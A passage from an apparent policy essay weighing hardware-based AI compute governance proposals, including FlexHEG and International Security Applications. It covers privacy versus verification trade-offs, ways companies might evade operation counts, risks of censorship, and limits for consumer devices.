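Ansari argues that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", and that better engineering alone cannot remove the conflict. FlexHEG's count of operations is an example. A company could train a model up to the limit, remove it from the chips and bring it back disguised as ordinary data for a supposedly new project, so that the count would restart at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect samples of incoming data, which reduces privacy, or that the device could refuse large amounts of data until months after someone had registered the data's fingerprint. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a company would need more than two years to reach 10^27 this way. The delay protects privacy better than inspection, but it only slows down cheats, and it would also hold up honest developers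 with new data.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that people whom a detector wrongly flags could produce a harmless example that causes the same mistake, instead of revealing their real work. A novelist could write a new paragraph that the device also blocks, send it to the manufacturer and keep the novel private. This would help correct the detector, but it would not prove that the original request was innocent.

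A more political objection is that a sealed rule-checker could be used to enforce other rules. A processor that can read everything entering and leaving a chip could look for banned opinions as well as banned training runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the checker could be a language model running on the device, which could judge far more than a counter can. O'Gara and colleagues count the hardware's flexibility as an advantage, because researchers cannot predict which uses policymakers will want or whether those uses will be desirable. Critics could cite the same uncertainty as a reason not to build it.

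To guard against this danger, *International Security Applications* relies mainly on requiring several states to approve each rule, and adds that countries could write limits into their laws or constitutions. It also argues that a device used only for verification gives governments no new power to restrict people, because the owner always knows what the device is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. This argument is reasonable for a country with independent courts, but it doesn't help an owner whose government has made the demand legal.

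Their other reply is that governments will adopt something this drastic only if they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, in which case they will impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEG could then make that oversight less intrusive. This argument is persuasive about the decision to install the hardware but less so about what happens afterwards, because a later government with a much weaker reason for oversight would find the hardware already in place.

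Both proposals are also for data centres. Buterin excludes consumer hardware, and *International Security Applications* says enforcement should apply only to specialised AI chips, not to personal communication devices. Much of FlexHEG's security depends on a register, random inspections and closely supervised factories, none of which would be practical for a billion laptops and phones. Owners also open their computers to replace a fan or a battery, which could falsely trigger a tamper sensor.

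FlexHEG's permanent permissions would exempt most local AI use. *International Security Applications* suggests setting them to allow roughly as much computing as anyone could get from a few consumer chips, and notes that nobody could then censor small models everywhere. Enforcing a rule about what people ask a model at home would require a device without those permissions.

For consumer chips, it mentions a small tax on hardware that can run any program or connect to other hardware at high speed, as a cheaper option. More people might then buy machines like games consoles, which can't easily run arbitrary software. These machines would need no detector for AI requests, but their owners would also find it harder to run lawful programs that the maker had not approved.
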